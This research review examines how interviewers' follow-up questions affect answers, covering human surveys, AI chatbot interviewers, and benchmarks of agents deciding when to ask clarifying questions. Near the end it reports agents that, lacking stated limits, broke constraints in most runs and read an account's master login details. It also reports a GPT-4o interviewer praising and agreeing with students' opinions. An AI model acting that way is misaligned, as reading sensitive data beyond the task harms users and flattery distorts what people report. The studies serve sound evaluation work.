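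The interviewers also followed up on the answer in different ways. Some used neutral probes, some asked about money, and some asked about contact with family and friends. The interviewees then rated how much growing older had affected several parts of their life, from 0 to 100. The median rating for contact with family and friends was 15 after neutral probes and 50 after questions about those contacts. Questions about money did not change the median rating for finances, which was 10 either way.

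The rise from 15 to 50 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only ten interviewers took part, and each used only one version of the questions, so an interviewer's own habits could look like an effect of the wording. Smit and colleagues calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance 3.5 percent of the time. If the interviewer effect, ρ, were only 0.01, that probability would be about 5.6 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. The effect of restricting the options remains significant after the same correction.

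The higher ratings may have been accurate. A question about friends could have reminded people of friends they had lost touch with, as a checklist reminds patients of symptoms.

### Inviting a yes

"You're still taking your pills every day, right?" makes yes the easiest answer. To answer truthfully, a user who has skipped some doses has to contradict the agent and admit to a lapse. People also tend to agree with an AI that asks whether it has understood them correctly. Asking on how many days the user took the pills avoids suggesting an answer.

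But a question that pushes people toward yes can sometimes offset their reluctance to say it. Smit and colleagues cite a 1970 experiment by Barbara Dohrenwend, which found that directive questions could increase reports of controversial behavior. They also cite a 1965 study in which answers to leading questions were no more distorted than answers to other questions.

A trial in American doctors' offices shows how a question that leans toward yes can improve the record. *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (Heritage, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) studied 20 family doctors and 224 patients with acute complaints. Patients listed their concerns on a form before the appointment. Each doctor saw the first four patients as usual. With later patients, half the doctors asked, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" once the patient had explained the main problem.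 The other doctors asked the same question with "something else" instead of "anything else".

"Any" usually appears in negative statements, such as "I don't have any pain", and "some" in positive ones, so asking about "something else" favors a yes. Of the patients who had come with more than one concern, 90 percent said yes to "something else" and 53 percent to "anything else". Asking about "something else" left 78 percent fewer of the patients' listed concerns unaddressed than the doctors' usual practice did, while "anything else" had no reliable effect. Neither question made appointments longer.

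If asking about "something else" had led patients to invent complaints, they would have raised more concerns that weren't on their forms, and they didn't. A patient who says yes to "something else" also has to say what it is, which makes it harder to agree just to be polite. But when the agent names the complaint itself, as in "Do you have some dizziness?", the user can agree without adding anything.

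A British trial with 320 patients did not get the same result. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues report that asking about "some other concerns" drew out no more concerns than asking about "any other concerns". But only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers left without raising something they had planned to discuss, so neither wording could have helped much. Many patients brought up their other concerns unprompted. The British question, "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", is also less natural English than the American one, which may have weakened its effect. Leydon and colleagues suggest that asking early in the appointment may matter more than choosing between "some" and "any".

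After hearing a user's main complaint, an agent has good reason to ask "Is there something else you want to tell me about?" before going into detail. The exact wording may not matter for users who already volunteer everything.

### Repeating a question until the answer changes

Rereading a question once is a neutral probe, but an interviewer who keeps returning to the same point may make the respondent think the first answer was unacceptable. The experiments above did not test repetition separately, but a transcript from Schober and colleagues shows how an interviewer who is apparently just trying to be precise can give this impression.

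The interviewer asked whether anyone in the household had a business or a farm. The respondent said Harry did, but he just worked as a gardener. The first answer was a hesitant yes.

The interviewer asked whether the gardening was "like a business of his". This was a reasonable attempt to settle the doubt, but the interviewer didn't explain what counts as a business. The respondent replied that Harry had done it on the side ever since he retired.

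Next, the interviewer asked whether Harry had a listing in the classified section of the phone book. This was the most useful question in the exchange because it asked for a fact that apparently bears on the official definition. But the interviewer immediately added "or is it on the side", repeating the respondent's own earlier words as an alternative. The respondent answered "No, no" and said it was just something Harry did on the side. That could mean Harry had no listing, or only that the respondent preferred the second description.

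The interviewer's next question went from clarifying the answer to suggesting one. The interviewer said the activity was "technically" not really a business and asked whether that was what the respondent was saying, though the respondent had said nothing like it. This asked the respondent to accept the interviewer's conclusion without hearing the definition behind it. The respondent agreed that it wasn't a business but said they would consider it work. The interviewer asked, "Okay, but not a business?" and the respondent said yes.

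By then, the interviewer had asked about the business four times since the first answer. Even the final "yes" is a little unclear, because people can say yes to a negative question to agree or to contradict it.

Schober and colleagues do not say whether "no" was correct, and it may have been. But a form that recorded only "no" would omit the respondent's initial "yes" and the remark that Harry's gardening was work. That remark could matter elsewhere, because the Current Population Survey also asks whether people did any work for pay.

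If advertising is one of the official tests, the interviewer could have said so and asked, "Does Harry advertise his gardening anywhere?" If the answers then settled the matter, the interviewer could have said, "By the survey's definition that isn't a business, so I'll put no." This still tells the respondent the answer, but it shows that the answer follows from the survey's definition, and the respondent can object if the interviewer has the facts wrong.

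### Why neutral wording is not enough

A neutral probe, such as "Whatever a business means to you," avoids suggesting an answer but leaves any existing misunderstanding in place. That is why people got just 27 percent of complicated cases right in laboratory interviews where interviewers could use only neutral probes.

Neutral probes may also discourage people from asking for help. Respondents whose interviewers used neutral probes asked for clarification on only 1.6 percent of questions, compared with 32.9 percent in the groups whose interviewers could explain terms. Perhaps people stop asking once they learn that the interviewer won't answer.

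Among the 11 interviewers who worked as usual, those with the most experience got the least accurate answers in complicated cases. They also tended to leave the script less often, although with so few interviewers this difference could be due to chance.

An interviewer's explanation can be wrong, but if it is given openly, the respondent has a chance to correct the mistake. In the main experiment, interviewers gave some inaccurate information in 20 cases, and respondents still answered correctly in 15 of them. One interviewer made up a definition of "pay" when asking whether a woman had done any work for pay. The respondent said the woman received no paychecks but got reduced tuition for her work. The interviewer then realized the difficulty and correctly explained that college assistantships count as pay.

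When an agent asks a user what "off" means, it has no official definition to explain. If an open question gets only a vague reply, repeating it is unlikely to help. The agent can instead offer a short list of symptoms that ends with "something else", so the user can reject all the symptoms listed.

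## What happens when the interviewer is a language model?

Older survey software could ask only the follow-up questions its designers had written in advance. A language model can write a new one after every answer. This lets it clear up doubts the designers didn't foresee, but it can also ask leading questions that nobody has reviewed. In July 2024, Barari and colleagues at NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, tested follow-up questions written by a model. Their chatbots used a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that was already old by then.

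About 1,800 people answered a web survey in a chat window. It asked about the country's most important problem, the state of the economy, their main source of news and their occupation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The first had no follow-up questions and used fixed lists of answers for some topics. In the second, people typed their answers, and the chatbot put each answer in a category and asked a confirmation probe, such as "I interpreted your answer as generally being about immigration. Is that correct?" If the person said no, or the chatbot had not found a category, it showed a list to choose from. In the third, the chatbot asked for more detail, or asked again if the answer was off topic. Apart from the list, the chatbots could ask only one probe per question, because earlier research had found that too many probes put people off.

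### Saying yes to the chatbot's guess

Three human coders later categorized 100 of the answers to each question, so the researchers could compare their judgments with what respondents had confirmed.

| Question | Chatbot right, according to respondents | Suggested categories that respondents confirmed | Suggested categories that coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 73.5% | 95.9% | 79.7% |
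| Economy: good or bad | 96.2% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Economy: reasons | 80.9% | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| Main source of news | 66.1% | 93.0% | 60.9% |
| Occupation | 84.8% | 91.8% | 77.9% |

The first column of percentages is mostly lower than the second because it also counts cases where the chatbot missed a category that the person then picked from the list.

On average, respondents confirmed 95 percent of the categories the chatbots suggested, but the coders agreed with only 75 percent. Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence. They also point out that fewer than 5 percent of respondents ended up under "none of the above", while the coders put 10 to 40 percent of answers there.

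Acquiescence probably does not explain the whole gap, because respondents know things about their answers that coders don't. Someone who types "Channel 4" may know that it is their local NBC station, which a coder would have to guess. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by deliberately suggesting a wrong category to some respondents and counting how many said yes.

The false yeses had little effect on the survey's totals. The share of people in each category was similar whether respondents confirmed their category or answered another version of the survey, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.88. People who rejected a category also often chose a related one, such as inflation instead of jobs. But a medication diary needs each entry to be right. If a user says yes to "Do you mean dizzy?" to be agreeable, the entry is wrong, and it looks more reliable than a guess because the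 user confirmed it.

Barari and colleagues suggest replacing the yes/no question with a list of categories in which the chatbot's guess is the default or suggested answer. A person who wants to be agreeable can say yes to a single guess without thinking, but has to compare the options to choose from a list. Marking one option as the default would bring back some of the pressure to agree, because accepting it is again the easiest response. In the Dutch experiment, people tended to take whatever option the interviewer offered, which is a reason to show the options without suggesting one. Barari and colleagues also propose giving everyone a fixed list with space for "other", and confirming only what people write in that space. They have not tested either idea.

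### What people add when a chatbot asks for more

Coders judged the quality of the answers about the country's main problem and the economy without knowing which version people had answered. When the chatbot had asked for more detail, the answers were more specific and more often included reasons. They were no more relevant or complete than answers without a follow-up, partly because nearly all the answers without one were already relevant.

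Answers to the follow-up questions also contained a wider mix of words, but those words were no more distinctive when compared with everyone else's answers. People seem to have expanded on what they had already said more than they introduced new ideas.

The chatbot probed 96 to 99 percent of answers, so it did little to pick out the ones that needed probing. When someone gave their occupation as "Contractor", it asked what type of contracting they did, and the answer could change the occupation code. When someone else named the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* as their news sources, it asked why they preferred them. The survey had asked only for the person's main source, so a better question would have been which of the two they used more.

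These questions make interviews longer and lead more people to drop out. The median interview took 2.5 minutes without follow-ups, 3.5 minutes with confirmation probes and 4.9 minutes with requests for detail, and the dropout rates were 6.7, 9.6 and 12.8 percent respectively. (These rates follow the paper's table. Its text attributes the most dropouts to confirmation probes.) People who finished the version with requests for detail rated the survey slightly less easy and satisfying and slightly more frustrating, by less than 5 percent of the scale. The ratings exclude people who dropped out, so they probably understate the annoyance. Confirmation probes had no measurable effect on the ratings.

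### An AI and a human in the same chat window

The NORC experiment had no human interviewers. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students in Copenhagen to chat with either an AI or a person about times they had needed help with their studies. The AI was OpenHermes 2.5, a small model with 7 billion parameters that ran on the researchers' own computers. The AI and the human interviewers had the same main questions and could add their own follow-ups. The students knew whether they were chatting with an AI or a person.

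| Average per interview | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Total characters typed by the student | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Seconds to produce the next question | 3 | 39 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The AI collected 65 percent more text than the human interviewers in about the same time, a median of 29 minutes compared with 28. It got 2.2 times as many answers, each about three quarters as long, though the difference in length could be due to chance. The number of questions also depended partly on the researchers' limit of 44, which 7 of the 20 AI interviews reached.

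The study is too small to show that students' answers to the AI were as specific as answers to the human interviewers. The results are consistent with an advantage of up to 0.7 points for the humans or 0.4 for the AI. Relevance scores were close to the maximum for both, so they show little except that students rarely strayed from the question.

Several features of the experiment favored the AI. The two human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and they had to type. The researchers also discarded the AI's four interviews from the first day, when it repeated questions and in one case produced long passages unrelated to the interview. They then revised the system.

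Students could press a button to skip a question. Five students interviewed by the AI did so, 22 times in all, and nobody interviewed by a human did. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, or that the AI's later probes may have felt repetitive. Either way, a skip leaves a visible gap in the record, which is better than an answer made up to get past the question.

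### Several questions at once

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice version of GPT-4o interview 15 university students about their use of AI. They gave it a short outline and told it to ask one question at a time, then classified all 428 of its turns. In 116 turns, it only acknowledged what the student had said, with a phrase such as "that's interesting". Just 21 turns, or 4.9 percent, were deepening probes, which asked for an example or more detail about an answer.

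That figure is a minimum because the researchers put any turn with two or more questions in a separate class, whatever the questions were about. Some of these 66 stacked turns may have included a request for detail. If all of them did, the share would be 20 percent.

Stacked questions appeared in 28.7 percent of the turns that contained a question, despite the instruction. They lose information because people often answer only the first part. Suppose the diary agent asks, "When did you start feeling off, and had you changed anything else that week?" and the user replies, "Tuesday." The diary now has a start date but nothing about other changes, and a doctor could assume there were none. Two yes/no questions together are worse. If the agent asks, "Are you sleeping badly, or have you lost your appetite?" and the user says, "Yes, a bit," nobody can tell which symptom they have.

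Zhang and colleagues report that students frequently left the later parts of a question unanswered, but they don't say how often. The NORC chatbot also asked several questions at once. After someone gave their news source as "Internet and my husband", it asked which websites they used and whether the husband shared articles or discussed the news with them.

An agent that notices the missing part can ask about it separately, but preventing the problem is more efficient. Since an instruction in the prompt was not enough for this model, Zhang and colleagues suggest having the system check, before speaking each question, that it asks only one thing and follows up on the previous answer. The check would add a delay, and the students already found the interviewer's pauses confusing, so the researchers propose running it while the person is still talking.

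The interviewer also endorsed opinions. One student described companies that use AI to generate data and train new employees. The interviewer praised the examples, added that AI could speed up learning and improve accuracy, and asked about downsides. When the student named some, the interviewer agreed with those too. Thanking someone for a clear example encourages them to continue, but agreeing with their opinion tells them what the interviewer thinks. Another student said the interviewer had "spun its own, I guess, bias". The study did not test whether these comments changed anyone's answers, though in the robbery experiment people remembered more false details after a chatbot had confirmed those details.

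### Asking the same question again

A more recent model made a different mistake, which was to repeat its questions. In *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 450 people talked to one of five AI interviewers about managing their weight, Asian American identity and politics, or using AI at work. All five systems used GPT-5.4 mini but had different instructions and designs. The researchers read the eight lowest-rated interviews for each system and found that repetitive questioning was the most common failure, especially by InterviewGPT, which tended to ask again when it did not get a sufficient answer. One person told it, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question ..."

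That person's answer was clear, but the system apparently treated a short answer as incomplete. An agent that does this will put the most pressure on people who have nothing to add, such as a user with no side effects to report.

LLMRoleplay collected the most relevant material and also asked many follow-up questions. It asked about every topic in its guide, probed when an answer lacked detail and moved on clearly when it had covered a topic. After one person said that older and younger Asian Americans differed politically, it asked for one or two examples of politicians, parties or policies that the two groups saw differently. All five systems used the same underlying model, so the difference between LLMRoleplay and InterviewGPT must come from how their designers set them up.

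Ivey and colleagues also read the interviews that people had found least comfortable. People who were reluctant to share personal information especially disliked detailed questions about topics such as discrimination, but instead of telling the interviewer, they often pressed a button to report the question or complained in the survey afterward. An agent that waits for "I'd rather not say" will therefore keep probing some people who want it to stop. The agent could tell users before a sensitive question that they can skip it.

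### Which follow-up gets the best answer?

In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025) compared four types of probe from the literature on interviewing. A GPT-4o chatbot talked to 64 people about stress caused by technology, using only one type of probe with each person. People could continue for as long as they liked and typed "goodbye" to stop. The examples below apply the four types to the user whose new pills make them feel "off".

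| Type of probe | Example | Answers from 16 people |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: what happened and what it was like | "What were you doing when you felt off?" | 317 |
| Idiographic: one particular occasion | "Can you tell me about a recent time you felt off?" | 228 |
| Clarifying: what a word means to the person | "What does 'off' mean to you?" | 338 |
| Explanatory: the reason | "Why do you think you feel off?" | 404 |

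Idiographic probes, which ask about a particular occasion, got the fewest answers but the best ones overall. Explanatory probes, which ask for reasons, got the most answers but the worst. The researchers scored each answer for relevance, specificity and clarity, and answers to explanatory probes scored lower than answers to idiographic ones on all three. People also found the explanatory questions more repetitive than the clarifying ones. An interviewer can ask "why?" after any answer, and people eventually run out of reasons.

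Tiredness could explain part of the difference in quality, since people who gave more answers may have put less effort into later ones. The researchers considered the number of messages when building their statistical models but left it out of the final versions. With only 16 people per type of probe, a few very talkative or terse people could also affect the results.

For symptoms, another reason to ask about an occasion first is that "Why do you feel off?" requires the user to judge the cause, as some participants in the malaria trials did before deciding what to report. The user can answer "Tell me about a recent time" with things they know, such as what they felt, when it happened and whether they had just taken a pill. That wording also doesn't suggest a symptom. If the diary has to distinguish dizziness from nausea, though, the agent may still need to ask a clarifying question afterward.

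### Unclear answers on the telephone

In a survey with fixed answers, the purpose of a follow-up question is often just to find out which answer the person meant. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) describe a system that called 104 members of a U.S. survey panel in March and April 2025. The researchers, some of whom work for the company that built the system, do not name its language model.

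In March, the system sometimes interpreted unclear answers without asking for clarification. If the options included "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal" and a person just said "liberal", it recorded "somewhat liberal", which was an unstated assumption. Before the April calls, the developers changed the system to ask again whenever more than one option might apply.

Asking "Would that be very liberal or somewhat liberal?" is unlikely to bias the answer, because both options come from the original question and the person's answer has already ruled out the rest. The Dutch interviewer who offered only "dissatisfied" and "very dissatisfied" left out options that the respondent might still have chosen.

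Of the people who answered at least one question, 32 percent finished the survey in March and 73 percent in April. The extra questions therefore don't seem to have driven many people away, but the improvement can't be attributed to them, because the developers had also reduced stuttering and long silences, and some people in April got a much shorter survey. Of those who got the long one, 57 percent finished. Leybzon and colleagues warn that a system can frustrate people until they hang up if it is too strict about which answers it accepts, and can collect poor data if it is too lenient. They did not measure whether asking again made the recorded answers more accurate.

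Re-asking can correct only the mistakes that the system detects. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review that shares some authors with the telephone study, describes another AI interviewer that could detect numbers outside the allowed range. It would ask again if someone claimed to work 200 hours a week, but not if someone who worked 55 hours said 40. Live speech recognition also gets about 11 percent of words wrong on average, according to the review. If the system transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" and both are within the allowed range, the range check won't catch the error.

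The review also found conflicting evidence on open-ended follow-ups. In one product-testing study, GPT-4's questions drew out less in-depth feedback than a fixed list of follow-ups that researchers had written. Other studies found that a language model's questions led to deeper answers. Tirumala and colleagues cite evidence that different instructions can greatly change how a model interviews people. This may explain some of the disagreement, and it fits the large differences between the five systems that all used GPT-5.4 mini.

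### When a follow-up changes the answer

Companies already use AI interviewers on a scale that human teams could hardly match. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 interviews that its Claude model conducted in 70 languages during one week in December 2025. Claude asked everyone the same questions, including what they would want AI to do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. It then sorted each person's wish into one main category.

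The follow-up questions affected the results. Many people started by talking about getting more work done. When Claude asked what that would make possible, some talked about a better life outside work instead. For example, someone who first wanted AI to handle their e-mail might say they really wanted more time with their family. In the final count, 19 percent of people mainly wanted to do better work and 11 percent mainly wanted more free time.

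Anthropic treats the later answer as the person's underlying wish. That may be right, since people often name a means before they think about the end. But the follow-up question presupposes a deeper hope behind the first answer, and most people can think of one if asked. A person can want both things. A team deciding whether to build an e-mail tool needs the first answer, while a researcher studying what people value may care more about the second. An agent that keeps only the second discards what the person said before anyone asked for a reason.

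Anthropic does not report how many people changed categories after the follow-up. It could find out by classifying the first answers separately. The large sample does not show whether the first answer or the later one is better, because the same model interviewed everyone. Anthropic also notes that the participants were active Claude users and that the interview asked about hopes before worries. Both may have made the answers more positive.

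### Longer answers and truer answers

Most of these studies measured whether answers were long, detailed, relevant or clear, none of which makes an answer true. In one of their main measures, Ivey and colleagues multiply the length of each answer by a relevance score from 0 to 2 and add up the results. A fully relevant answer of 100 words scores 200, and one of 40 words scores 80, even if both contain the same facts and the longer one adds a mistake. Guven and colleagues acknowledge that length may reflect wordiness as much as depth.

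Asking people whether they were accurate doesn't solve this. When Jacobsen and colleagues compared four types of probe, people rated how well their answers reflected their thoughts, feelings and experiences. The average ratings ranged from 5.9 to 6.8 out of 7, with no reliable difference between the types. The study had no other measure of accuracy, and people who have forgotten or misunderstood something will usually still believe they answered well.

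One large study compared what people told an AI interviewer with evidence of what people do. Before the 80,508 interviews, Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals about how they used AI at work. Of these, 65 percent said AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35 percent said it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's separate analysis of real conversations with Claude, people worked with Claude on 47 percent of tasks and had Claude do 49 percent for them.

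The professionals may have described their use of AI as more collaborative than it was. But the two sets of figures come from different people, and one counts people while the other counts tasks. Anthropic also notes that people may rework Claude's output after the recorded conversation ends, and may use other companies' models for other work. A fair comparison would need interviews and usage records from the same people.

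In the earlier experiments, researchers could check answers against the robbery films and household receipts. Without such a record, a detailed answer can easily be mistaken for a correct one. Suppose an AI asks the person with the receipt for a floor lamp whether they bought any furniture, and then asks for more detail. "Yes, a tall brass floor lamp for the living room" is specific, relevant and clear, so it would score well in most of these studies. But it is wrong, because the survey doesn't count lamps as furniture.

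The follow-up question did not correct the mistake, but it did bring out the lamp, which a bare "yes" would have hidden.

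## How well do AI agents judge when to ask?

An AI interviewer that misses a detail leaves a gap or a mistake in the record. An agent that carries out requests can also act on the mistake, for instance by sending the wrong file or opening one the user wanted to keep private. An agent under-asks when it proceeds without information the task needs, and over-asks when it interrupts the user for information it could find itself or do without.

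### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains the thinking behind the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI expects agents to fill in the details of an underspecified instruction themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. By that standard, an agent could choose a report's layout without asking, but should be much more careful about choosing which files to delete.

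OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what someone wants. An agent that follows this guidance can often check what it already knows instead of asking. But a remembered preference may be out of date, and the user may not realize that the agent is relying on it.

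The 2025 version of the Spec told the assistant to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice. Anthropic's guidance is also similar. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when there is genuine ambiguity. Words like "appropriate" and "genuine" leave a lot to the model's judgment. Researchers test that judgment by giving agents deliberately incomplete requests.

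### How researchers make a request incomplete

Most of these tests start with a complete task and a way to check the result. Researchers then remove part of the instruction or make it vague, and see how the agent handles it. In many tests, another language model plays a user who knows the missing details and can answer questions about them.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to remove information. The table shows each one applied to an invented request, "Move my check-up to the first week of May."

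| Method | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| Delete the detail | "Move my check-up." |
| Replace it with vague words | "Move my check-up to that other week." |
| Replace it with a generic phrase | "Move my check-up to an appropriate date." |

To decide which details to remove, a language model rates each one from 0 to 1 for how much the task depends on it (criticality) and how easily an agent could guess it (guessability):

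priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A detail that is essential (1) and half guessable (0.5) gets a priority of 0.5. A detail that an agent is certain to guess correctly gets 0, however essential it is.

These ratings are only predictions, so Pu and colleagues also ran agents on the shortened tasks. If the agents always failed, the missing detail was critical. If they always reached the same correct result, they had worked out the detail and did not need to ask. Other tasks fell in between, with the agents succeeding only sometimes.

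The trials also showed that some shortened tasks give no sign that anything is missing. For example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes "Find me all users" without its age limit, which is a complete request for something else. An agent can't tell from the shorter version that an age limit was removed, so it would be unfair to mark it down for not asking. Pu and colleagues discarded such cases and kept 285 shortened tasks. Their simulated user answers only questions about the removed details and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment.

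### Research agents that answer a different question

Wen and colleagues used a language model to make nearly 900 research questions from three collections vaguer. The model removed limits on scope, replaced technical terms with everyday words, deleted preferences about the answer, or did all three. The researchers checked the new questions by hand and gave them to three deep research agents without mentioning that anything was missing. Another model scored how well each answer met the original question's requirements.

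The table shows what happened when the questions lacked every kind of detail. The ranges cover the three collections.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% | 26–65% |
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% | 36–63% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% | 40–60% |

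GPT-5.4 asked most often, but still in under 20 percent of runs, and in under 10 percent when the questions lacked only one kind of detail. DR Tulu may have asked rarely partly because its public version treats every message as a new question, so it could not have used a reply.

Asking may have lowered GPT-5.4's scores, because a question to the user can't supply the content that the scoring model checked for. But in the collection where GPT-5.4 asked most, asking can't explain most of the drop in its average score from 0.610 to 0.215. Even if every run in which it asked had scored zero, the other runs would have averaged only about 0.26.

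One original question was about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader might not notice that the agent had answered a broader question, because blurring questions did not reliably change how well the cited sources supported the claims.

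It is less clear that the agent should have asked. A question about tranexamic acid for bleeding is complete in itself, like "Find me all users", and a librarian might have answered it without hesitation. Unlike Pu and colleagues, Wen and colleagues did not screen out such cases, so the agents probably acted reasonably in some of the runs where they showed no sign of noticing a missing detail. Other missing details made no difference. DR Tulu still got full marks when the words "moderate-to-severe" were removed from a question about methotrexate for eczema.

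For three of the four kinds of blurring, agents that stated an assumption lost more points than agents that showed no sign of noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large. If so, the lower scores came from the harder questions, not from stating assumptions. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can see and correct it.

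When a question lacked detail, more of the agents' search words came from neither the question nor anything they had read. The agents were apparently filling the gap from their training. Wen and colleagues suggest that developers could use this as a warning sign. An agent that notices itself adding a country or a patient group that nobody mentioned could ask about it before spending an hour on the report.

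### Missing goals and missing limits

In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues compared six kinds of gap in 48 computer tasks. They paired each of five models with each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and controls what it sees. Every pair attempted every version of every task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task without breaking any constraint, including those the instruction no longer mentioned.

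Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced that run's result with the agent's average result on the full instruction.

| Defect in the instruction | Agent asked | Finished the task | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
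| Missing goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last column is an optimistic estimate for each question, based on the assumptions that the user supplies all the missing information, however narrow the question, and that the agent uses the reply as well as if it had been in the original instruction.

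Answers would help most when the goal is missing, nearly tripling the success rate. Agents asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one, probably because an ambiguous goal let them pick one interpretation and continue. Pu and colleagues similarly found that vague wording such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail may have helped them notice the gap.

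Even when the goal was missing, the agents' questions reached only 37 percent of the failures that full information could have fixed. Agents also sometimes stopped without asking for help. With one pairing of model and harness, 112 runs with a missing goal ended unfinished but within the constraints, and in 57 of them the agent had not asked the user anything.

Missing constraints are more dangerous because a user who checks only whether the task was finished won't see the problem. Without the constraints, agents finished slightly more tasks than with the full instruction, but broke at least one constraint in over 95 percent of runs. In one task, an agent had to create a storage area in an online account. It succeeded in all three runs with either instruction, but it read the account's profile and master login details only when the constraints were missing.

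The version with ambiguous constraints also left out some warnings. In another task, the full version marked two sets of material as private or secret, while the ambiguous version presented them as useful for checking the work. Agents might be more careful with files plainly labeled as secret.

An agent can't ask about every rule a user might have forgotten to mention, but it can ask just before it does something sensitive. For example, it could ask, "This file contains the account's master password. May I open it?" Huang and colleagues recommend that developers let agents ask questions before any action that depends on an unsettled requirement. This would also fit OpenAI's emphasis on controlling side effects.

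How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs with a defective instruction when they used a harness called NullClaw, and in between 8.5 and 10.7 percent when they used the other three. Setup also made a difference among the AI interviewers that shared one model.

### Asking too much and too little

Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning the simulated user. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks that involved using software tools, and counted a task as solved if it succeeded at least once in three tries. Opus solved all 100 with the full instructions, 47 with a detail missing, and 78 with a detail missing when it could ask questions. The fall from 100 to 47 is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers chose only tasks that Opus and two other models had solved, and half the missing details were ones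 whose removal had made agents fail every time. The rise from 47 to 78 is a fairer measure of how much asking helps, since both figures come from the same incomplete instructions.

Another language model then read the runs in which agents had asked something and labeled what had gone wrong.

| Model | Over-asked | Under-asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 25% |
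| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 31% |

The models differ much more in over-asking than in under-asking. GPT-5.2 over-asked almost five times as often as Gemini 3 Flash but still under-asked in about a fifth of its runs, so an agent that asks unnecessary questions can still fail to ask a necessary one.

The right-hand column probably understates under-asking, because it leaves out runs in which the agent asked nothing. On a set of code repair tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never used the question tool and Gemini 3 Pro used it in 12 percent of runs, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 solved 91 percent of the shortened tasks when it could ask and 69 percent when it couldn't, while the Gemini models gained little or nothing from being able to ask. On the tool-use tasks, though, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the same 32 points as GPT-5.2 with fewer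 than half as many questions.

The wording of questions was a problem even more often than their number. The labeling model flagged the wording in 97 percent of GPT-5.2's runs and 45 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's, most often because the agent had combined several questions into one, as AI interviewers also do.

How much an agent asks also depends on what it is told about the user. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, to be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124. The gain from asking, measured by how much of each task the model got right, fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. So a developer can correct some over-asking with a sentence in the instructions, but may also lose some useful questions.

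### Questions that the user can answer

A question about something important is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem using real bug reports from open-source projects. They hid some of the information and had a model write questions before a separate coding agent tried to fix the bug. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the complete report.

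The researchers called a question answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something a user could copy, run or see.

| Answerable | Not answerable |
|---|---|
| "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |

A user can paste a stack trace, the list of steps a program prints when it crashes, without understanding it. The agent may need to know the order in which middleware, the software that connects parts of a system, runs, but the user probably can't see that. Similarly, someone can say whether they feel worse after standing up, but not whether their blood pressure has dropped, unless they have measured it.

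The complete report is only a rough guide to what users know. A user could probably look up their Python version in a few seconds, but if the report never gave it, a question about it would count as unanswerable.

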